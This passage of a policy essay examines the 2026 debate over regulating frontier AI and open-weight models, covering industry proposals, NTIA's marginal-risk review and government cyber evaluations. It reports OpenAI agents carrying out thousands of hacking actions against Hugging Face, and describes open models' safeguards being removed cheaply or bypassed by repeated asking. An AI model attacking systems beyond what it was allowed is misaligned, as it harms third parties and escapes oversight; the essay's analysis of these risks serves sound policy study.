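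### The proposals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, the three executives LeCun had accused, or their companies, had set out in some detail what they wanted. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposed that CAISI, a federal centre for testing AI, evaluate the most capable models before release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful models had become dangerous enough to need binding rules.

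In July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as one example, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Two weeks later, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision.

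| Proposal | Who would be covered | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2 June | Developers of the most capable models | None. CAISI could only recommend changes |
| Amodei, 10 June | Developers above a computing threshold | The government could block or reverse a release |
| Altman, 1 July | Countries and companies that joined the forum | Not specified. Members that followed the rules would get access to the technology |
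| Hassabis, 14 July | Developers of models with high enough test scores, open or closed | None at first. Later, a model would have to pass before release in the United States |

Axios observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb". Open-source advocates made the same argument in 2023. It applies to any developer near the frontier but less to others, because OpenAI wanted to limit compulsory evaluation to the most capable systems, and Hassabis would exempt models from start-ups and universities unless they reached the frontier.

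Hassabis's definition of the frontier could nevertheless cover some small companies. A computing threshold exempts anyone who cannot afford a huge training run. A threshold based on test scores would cover a start-up that found a cheap way to match the leaders, which is the kind of company most likely to threaten them. That makes sense if the aim is safety, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous if it was cheap to build. But such a start-up would lose the exemption that made a high computing threshold a good answer to worries about competition.

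To prevent delays, OpenAI proposed giving CAISI a legal deadline and letting developers release a model without penalty if CAISI missed it. OpenAI also asked companies to secure their "unreleased" weights, which leaves them free to publish weights later. Amodei wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights, but did not explain in his essay how a company that publishes them could comply. His plan would probably be the hardest for open developers, because the government could refuse a release and the developer could not undo a release it had already made.

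Hassabis's plan carries the greatest risk of regulatory capture. The industry would provide most of the money, and the leading companies would help develop the first tests. The proposed body might even coordinate a slowdown among them, which competition authorities would normally view with suspicion. The plan includes some protection: independent experts and open-source representatives would have seats on the board, and the body would eventually write tests that the companies could not see in advance. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Bloomberg reported three days after Hassabis published the plan that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA.

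These differences are some evidence about motives. A regulator's power to block releases would be especially useful to a company that wanted to keep out competitors, and OpenAI did not ask for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this omission as the sharpest contrast with Anthropic's plan. OpenAI did want federal agencies to stop using leading models that had not undergone a recognised evaluation, which could help established suppliers win government contracts.

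Amodei did ask for the power to block releases, but he wanted safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He wrote that laws passed in 2023 or 2024 would have risked imposing pointless requirements, so Anthropic had supported transparency laws first. He gave this account later, as one of the people accused, and LeCun would not have to accept it.

The companies also had a more ordinary reason to want formal rules in 2026, because the government was already controlling their releases without them. In June, a Commerce Department order on foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models temporarily, and OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to government-approved partners. These measures show that controls on the most powerful models can burden the leading companies too, although neither was a licence. Altman told world leaders that month not to "cede your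 responsibilities to AI labs like mine", according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026).

### The letter of 24 July 2026

NVIDIA, Meta, Mozilla and others published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter defending open weights, ten days after Hassabis's plan came out. Its signatories later grew to more than 250 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

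The signatories stressed competition, arguing that open weights create rivalry between cloud companies, chipmakers and application developers as well as between model developers, and that customers who can run a model themselves depend less on one supplier. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and invest in shared datasets. The last two requests partly answer Widder and colleagues' objection that free weights are not enough.

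They also defended distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, as a normal technique that the government should not confuse with theft. Meta's own licence for Llama 2 had forbidden using distillation to build competing language models.

OpenAI and Google signed the letter, which is odd if they were trying to get open models banned. But they signed almost three years after LeCun made the accusation, and their interests may have changed since. The letter is also compatible with their own proposals, because a government can require tests without prohibiting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but that is very different from lobbying for a ban. It might have objected to the passage on distillation or to the whole argument, or had some other reason.

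Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an obvious reason to sign. They rent out the computers on which many businesses run open models, so they can make money from a model that its developer gives away. Their signatures fit Widder and colleagues' view that open models suit very large companies.

### Whether the warnings were sincere

Even if licences would have helped OpenAI and Altman knew it, he could still have believed that AI might cause human extinction. The owner of a smoke alarm company profits from people's fear of fire, but may well fear fire too. To show that Altman or Amodei was insincere, LeCun would have needed evidence such as a private message dismissing the danger, or conduct that made no sense for someone who believed in it.

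Several of the people who gave the warnings had no AI company to protect. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio and Tegmark were academics. Restrictions on open weights would have hurt the business of one signatory of the extinction statement, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. People could therefore reach the same conclusion as the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic without sharing their commercial interests, though this doesn't prove that those executives were sincere.

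OpenAI's treatment of GPT-2, an early language model, is the hardest case for both sides to explain. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit, withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. It had no dominant product to defend, which suggests that the concern was real. But the following month it announced that it was becoming a profit-making company, and in July it announced a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Widder and colleagues pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is.

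In August 2019, researchers at Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, and in November OpenAI released the original, saying it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. OpenAI had greatly overestimated the danger. The mistake is a reason to demand evidence when a company says a model is too dangerous to publish, but OpenAI could have made it honestly.

### Meta's own interests

Meta was an incumbent too, and it had commercial reasons to give models away. In 2023 Zuckerberg told investors that PyTorch, Meta's free software for building AI, had been "very valuable" because outside developers' work fitted easily into Meta's systems. Improvements to Llama could help Meta in the same way. Cheap open models also put pressure on the prices OpenAI and Google can charge. IBM, Meta's partner in the AI Alliance, had similarly invested $1 billion in the open-source operating system Linux in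 1999, partly to weaken Microsoft.

A warning about extinction is not wrong merely because a company profits from it, and the same is true of Meta's warnings about licensing.

Meta's later conduct shows how much its openness depended on its own decisions. It turned to closed models for a time. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Meta then released an open-weight model on 10 August 2026 and promised more, while Zuckerberg asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) covers the accompanying statement.

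On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at a time. Meta advertises the model as able to run on Apple's high-end desktop computers (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Meta had given the model extra safety training and had judged that it met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework. Companies can also get it through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

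This is good news for start-ups that want a powerful model without training one, but Meta could keep its next model closed again.

LeCun was no longer there to argue for openness inside Meta. On 19 November 2025 he told colleagues that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, and Meta planned to become a partner in it, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, intended to build AI systems that can understand the physical world and plan. LeCun had told the Financial Times that language models lacked these abilities.

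As a founder, he now has a reason to dislike rules that make it harder to enter the market. But the start-up was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before its launch, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune, so it could probably afford the $10 million licence in the example.

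## Do open weights add risk? The NTIA review and the evidence since

A government might accept some loss of competition if limits on open weights prevented enough harm. How much harm they would prevent depends on what criminals could do without the weights. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other tools already allow. In 2023 neither camp had good measurements of it. Section 4.6 of President Biden's executive order required NTIA to study open weights, and the agency built its review around marginal risk.

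### A worked comparison

Suppose that 1,000 criminals each try to break into the computer network of a different small firm. The figures are illustrative.

| What the criminals can use | Successful break-ins |
|---|---|
| Search engines and free hacking software | 20 |
| The same, plus a closed model | 30 |
| The same, plus a closed model and an open one | 45 |

Without either model, 20 criminals succeed by following published guides. Ten more succeed with the closed model by disguising their requests or buying access to someone else's account. The closed model refuses to help the others, or the company shuts down their accounts. Another 15 succeed with the open model because they can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching.

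The marginal risk of the open model is therefore 15 break-ins. Blaming it for all 45 would overstate that risk threefold. The signatories of Mozilla's joint statement only pointed out that criminals abuse closed models too, which doesn't account for additional break-ins like these 15.

If the open model were much weaker than the closed one, it might add only one or two break-ins. If criminals could already download another model just as good, the new one would add almost none. The small firms could also use the open model. If it helped them fix enough flaws, the total might fall to 25, fewer than with the closed model alone. LeCun expected something like this when he said AI would help defenders.

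NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater from open models than from closed ones. It had to be greater from large models than from search engines, other technologies and AI models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It also had to be greater from future open models than from those already available, since no rule could recall released weights.

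The last condition makes it easy to overlook a gradual build-up. If each year's best open model adds five break-ins to the previous year's total, no single release looks alarming, but after six years the total has risen by 30. NTIA partly anticipated this, warning that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish another. It also recommended setting a threshold for each danger, which could reveal a build-up if officials compared the total with the threshold rather than only comparing each model with the last.

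### The 2024 consultation

On 26 February 2024, NTIA asked the public for written comments by 27 March (Federal Register, 2024). It described how small businesses and universities used open models, and noted that innovation could suffer if only a few organisations had access to powerful ones. The two camps had never disagreed much about the benefits of open models, and to support the claim that these models help to share the benefits of AI, NTIA cited the paper by Seger and colleagues, who wanted developers to withhold some weights.

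The NTIA received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024). Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology organised a letter to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, which nearly 50 organisations and individuals signed. According to Mozilla, the signatories included science policy think tanks, computer scientists and campaigners against housing discrimination.

The signatories argued that open models benefit research, competition, civil rights and security, and that officials should compare the risks of open models with those of closed ones. Where openness does make a risk worse, they said, rules on how people use AI are more likely to work than limits on sharing models. They also said that the government should actively promote openness and that the national security agencies should not decide the policy alone.

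The letter was more useful to officials than the joint statement of 2023 because it gave them a specific comparison to make. The signatories cited research from Stanford and Princeton that had found limited evidence of new risks from open models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the benefits were "rather clear, while the risks compared to closed models aren't". He summarized the research fairly, but the unmeasured risks may still be large.

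The point about regulating uses is in some tension with Surman's evidence to the Senate four months earlier, when he argued against regulating applications alone. A supporter of both documents could reply that holding a developer liable for a faulty model is different from stopping it from publishing one. The letter's coalition was also much broader than Mozilla.

NTIA compared open models with closed ones, as the signatories wanted. The signatories may not have been the reason, since NTIA reported that commenters generally agreed with this approach. Even Anderljung and colleagues had judged a model's danger by how much having access to it increased the risk.

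### What NTIA concluded

NTIA published its report on 30 July 2024. Its discussion of public safety focused on whether open models would help people make weapons of mass destruction or attack computers.

The agency stated that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information already on the internet. This was more confident than its other remark about weapons, that the comparison with closed models and search engines "remains unclear". It also conflicts with Anthropic's 2023 tests, which found that a model without safeguards could help somewhat more than the internet alone.

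NTIA added that information may not be the main obstacle, because a person also needs materials, laboratory equipment and skill. LeCun had said much the same about biological weapons. But the agency thought future models might be more dangerous if developers trained them on confidential data or made them much better at multi-step reasoning. It was also concerned that specialised biological design tools might produce new information instead of repeating public information.

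NTIA expected the biggest near-term effect on hacking to be in phishing and similar scams, in which criminals persuade people to hand over passwords or money. It cited a report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain employees' login details, and worried that a surge in automated attacks could overwhelm the police. But hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, and experienced criminals might not bother to learn new ones, so the agency called the marginal risk uncertain.

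NTIA also found that open weights can help defenders. A bank can train an open model on its own confidential records to spot attacks, without sending those records to another company. Security teams can also rehearse against the models that attackers are likely to use. But NTIA noted that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

NTIA concluded that the evidence was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. This was a good result for Meta, Mozilla and Andreessen Horowitz, because developers could go on publishing weights. But NTIA had not found that open models were safe, and it had too little evidence to judge models that did not exist yet.

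NTIA's *Recommendations* explains why the agency preferred to wait. A ban on publishing weights would have stopped researchers and officials from learning about the risks, and would have burdened everyone who used open models. It would also have worked poorly unless other countries agreed to it. NTIA thought the best way to reduce a risk was often to intervene somewhere other than the weights, for example by controlling dangerous materials or filtering phishing emails better. Supporters of openness had liked this approach in the executive order.

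NTIA nevertheless kept the option of restricting future models. The possible measures it listed included a complete ban on releasing a model, a rule that developers could offer it only through their own servers, and licensing before release. It suggested that websites might have to remove restricted weights. Existing export law might allow some of this, and the rest would need an act of Congress. On licensing, the report went further than the executive order, which had not included any.

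### Monitoring, and the risk of learning too late

NTIA advised the government to monitor the models and be ready to act. Officials would choose specific dangers and, for each one, decide in advance which measurements would serve as a warning, set a threshold, and prepare possible responses. They would pay particular attention to closed models, because open models would probably match the best closed models' abilities within months or years. Where the law allowed, the government could require audits of closed models to learn what open models might soon be able to do.

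The NTIA called the delay between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it the "policymaking runway". If a closed model could break into well-defended networks in January and an open model could do so in July, officials would have six months to strengthen defences or restrict the open model's release. After July, a restriction could not fully remove the ability from open models.

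NTIA acknowledged two weaknesses in this plan. The government lacked the staff and systems to monitor many of the risks. And researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify a restriction might come only after the weights were public. Seger and colleagues had wanted developers to withhold highly capable models for this reason, since nobody can recall weights once they are public.

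NTIA also found that the executive order's definition was quickly becoming outdated. An 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's Llama 3 family, released after Biden signed the order, was too small to meet the definition. But on several tests it outperformed the largest Llama 2 model, which was big enough. This supports LeCun's prediction that fixed technical limits would soon become outdated, though he was referring to limits on computing power. NTIA responded by judging models by what they could do as well as by their size.

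### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers have since estimated how many months open models lag behind the frontier, mainly in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models were four to seven months behind. In the institute's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

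The institute gave each model 70 short security problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert. It also had the models attack a simulated company network with about 20 machines. That attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert roughly 20 hours.

Around the same time, its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the model with others on overall ability as well as hacking.

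| Tester and test | Open model | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short security problems | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short security problems | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |

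An earlier estimate covered Chinese models in general, which include most of the best open ones. Mahmood (2026) told a House committee in April 2026 that, according to the research group Epoch AI, Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind the American frontier since 2023.

The gap between open and closed models can be larger on the hardest tasks than on average. In July the British and American testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. The best closed models exploited about 20 of the flaws to run any code on the target, the most serious result an attacker can achieve, while Kimi K3 did this with none.

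Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulation had no security staff and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company might have stopped it.

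Two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had shown unusually large advances in hacking ability that April, and UK AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match them. By September, an open model apparently had. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that an American AI developer had tested the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), the company that made GLM-5.2. The developer found that the model could build complete tools for exploiting software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US government's standards agency also called the model the most capable open model yet at hacking.

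These findings support parts of both camps' predictions. Anderljung and colleagues had noted that other developers usually catch up within one or two years. In hacking, open models now catch up in about half a year or less, which supports the advocates' doubt that keeping weights private would hold back an ability for long. But the people who wanted restrictions were right not to judge future open models by Llama 2, because within three years of its release, developers were publishing models that could carry out parts of a serious attack without help.

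The House committee also attributed the short gap to copying. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American closed models and imitate their abilities. If so, keeping the weights private did not fully protect the models' abilities, although the companies could at least try to detect and close the accounts.

### Misuse of open models

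Tests of a model's ability don't measure how much help criminals can get from it. When the British and American testers compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they turned off the closed models' safeguards to see what the models could do, but customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with whatever safeguards its developer had given it.

So a weaker open model could be more useful to a criminal than a stronger closed one. Suppose a closed model can solve 20 problems out of 40 but agrees to help a criminal with only three, while an open model can solve ten and helps with all ten. The criminal gets more than three times as much help from the open model, even though it is half as capable. The marginal risk of open weights can therefore be substantial even while open models trail closed ones.

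Safeguards on other open models did little to stop UK AISI's testers either. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times. The House committee estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. Seger and colleagues had predicted that safeguards on open models would be easy to remove, and this part of their case has held up best.

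The models also differ in price. At the developers' advertised rates, one attempt on the simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus. This matters most against badly protected targets, where repeated attempts may succeed.

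Criminals have begun to use such models. Over several days in late September and early October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committee cited public reports that the attacker used a DeepSeek model and a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security. This is better evidence of misuse than anything available in 2023, but determining the marginal risk would require knowing whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools or a closed model.

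The South Korean breaches support the warning that criminals would use open weights. But attackers may also be able to buy illicit access to closed models. If so, publishing fewer weights would remove only one of their options.

The targets can also protect themselves. UK AISI noted that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and AI-based defences. If such precautions stop most attacks, the advocates were right that governments can reduce much of the harm without restricting weights.

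Nearly all this evidence is about computer security. UK AISI cautioned against using its results to draw conclusions about other abilities, so they don't show whether open models help people make biological weapons, the danger that the 2023 papers used most often to justify licensing. A model can complete a cyberattack by itself, whereas someone making a pathogen still has to do laboratory work.

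### Open models in defence

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, a developer of closed models, broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported Hugging Face's finding that two OpenAI models had carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model because closed American models were no help.

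The incident is the best example for the advocates' claim that defenders need open models. OpenAI's models did harm even though their weights were private, and a model that Hugging Face could run itself helped limit the harm. NTIA had expected this kind of benefit two years earlier.

Hugging Face needed a capable model that would work on a real attack, and a company with closed models could have supplied one. OpenAI told Axios (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026) that it wanted a national framework to get the most powerful tools "into the hands of cyber defenders". Developers could, for instance, vet security teams in advance and give them versions with fewer safeguards. But a small firm may not think to apply until it is under attack, when an open model would be available at once.

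UK AISI thought that defenders could use the months before open models catch up to find and fix flaws with the best closed models. This works only for defenders who have access to those models. If a company lets only a few large organisations use its strongest model, a school or a small hospital may be unprotected for the whole period.

Open developers can create a short delay of their own. In August Z.ai warned that its GLM-5.3 model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would wait two weeks before publishing the weights, while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. Seger and colleagues had recommended releasing capable models in stages. Two weeks is long enough to correct some faults in the model, but not for companies worldwide to repair their networks. People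 may also be able to remove the improved safeguards once they have the weights.

Access to open models also affects research. In 2023 Meta offered itself as the main supplier of models that academics could study. By 2026 researchers who wanted such models often depended on developers in China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

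### American policy after the report

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order less than six months after NTIA's report came out. NTIA had compared its plan with restricting open weights and with promoting them, and the new administration chose to promote them. The Jerusalem Post reported that Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for developers to make open-source and open-weight models freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify. This was closer to what Andreessen Horowitz had wanted in 2023 than anything in Biden's order.

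The plan also told the Commerce Department to study whether Chinese models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's views. Officials also considered stricter measures that year. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a possible order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed their security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department considered using its Entity List too, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence.

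On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order requiring a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. Officials showed the system to AI companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covered only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that posed a national security risk, and gave the government 30 days to review them. It also said that nothing in it restricted open models after release.

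The choice gave supporters of open models nearly everything they could have asked for, but it is hard to defend on safety grounds. Testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall published weights. NTIA had recommended deciding which powerful models needed testing before anyone published their weights.

A practical reason for the exemption was that many of the best open models were Chinese, and their developers had little incentive to volunteer for an American test. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the system "was never going to be the right tool" for them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a political reason. He thought the administration seemed less afraid of competition from China than of a few closed companies dominating AI, a fear much like LeCun's in 2023.

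Supporters of open models had access to the White House by then. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, had publicly championed them, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which develops open models and sells the chips to run them, met Trump the week before officials presented the system. Dozens of companies had just signed the industry's letter defending open weights. None of this proves that lobbying produced the exemption, but the circumstantial case is stronger than for section 4.6 because the appeals came before the decision and the exemption was explicit.

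The exemption soon looked temporary. Mitchell reported that, at the meeting on 4 August, officials told companies they were considering adding open models. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), citing WIRED, described a plan to include them once they matched the leading models' abilities. Seger and colleagues had wanted something similar in 2023, but the White House plan was weaker because developers could decline the test.

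Outsiders cannot easily tell how the system would treat a particular model. The White House did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" and had still not published the system in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). NTIA had wanted the government to publish test results as far as possible so that outsiders could also judge the risks.

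### The House report on Chinese models

Congress treated open models mainly as a matter of competition with China. In April 2026 two House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese models. They later questioned DoorDash too. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

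The committees reported on 20 November that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best American systems. The two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared this with the spread of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. They thought AI models would be harder to remove, because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone where it came from.

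Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counted 12 recommendations. The committees wanted the government to support an American open-weight programme and bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also wanted companies to list the AI models in their products.

These proposals suit the advocates better than they may appear to, because the committees wanted more open models, provided they were American. Casado had warned senators in 2023 that China might set the world's norms for AI, and supporters of openness later argued that customers without an American open model would use a Chinese one. The chairmen accepted most of that argument, but they also repeated the restrictionists' main point about weights, that altered copies are hard to trace.

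However, the recommendations address different dangers from the one in South Korea. Barring Chinese models from federal contracts could protect an agency from a hidden fault or from depending on a foreign supplier. It would not stop criminals from downloading the weights. And if an American company published a model equally good at hacking, criminals could misuse it in the same way. The committees' plan for American open models therefore still needs a way to decide when a model is too dangerous to publish, a question NTIA left open.

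China's government may reduce the supply of open models before Washington decides. The House committee cited reports that Beijing had considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Some Chinese licences already required large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, as Llama 2's licence had.
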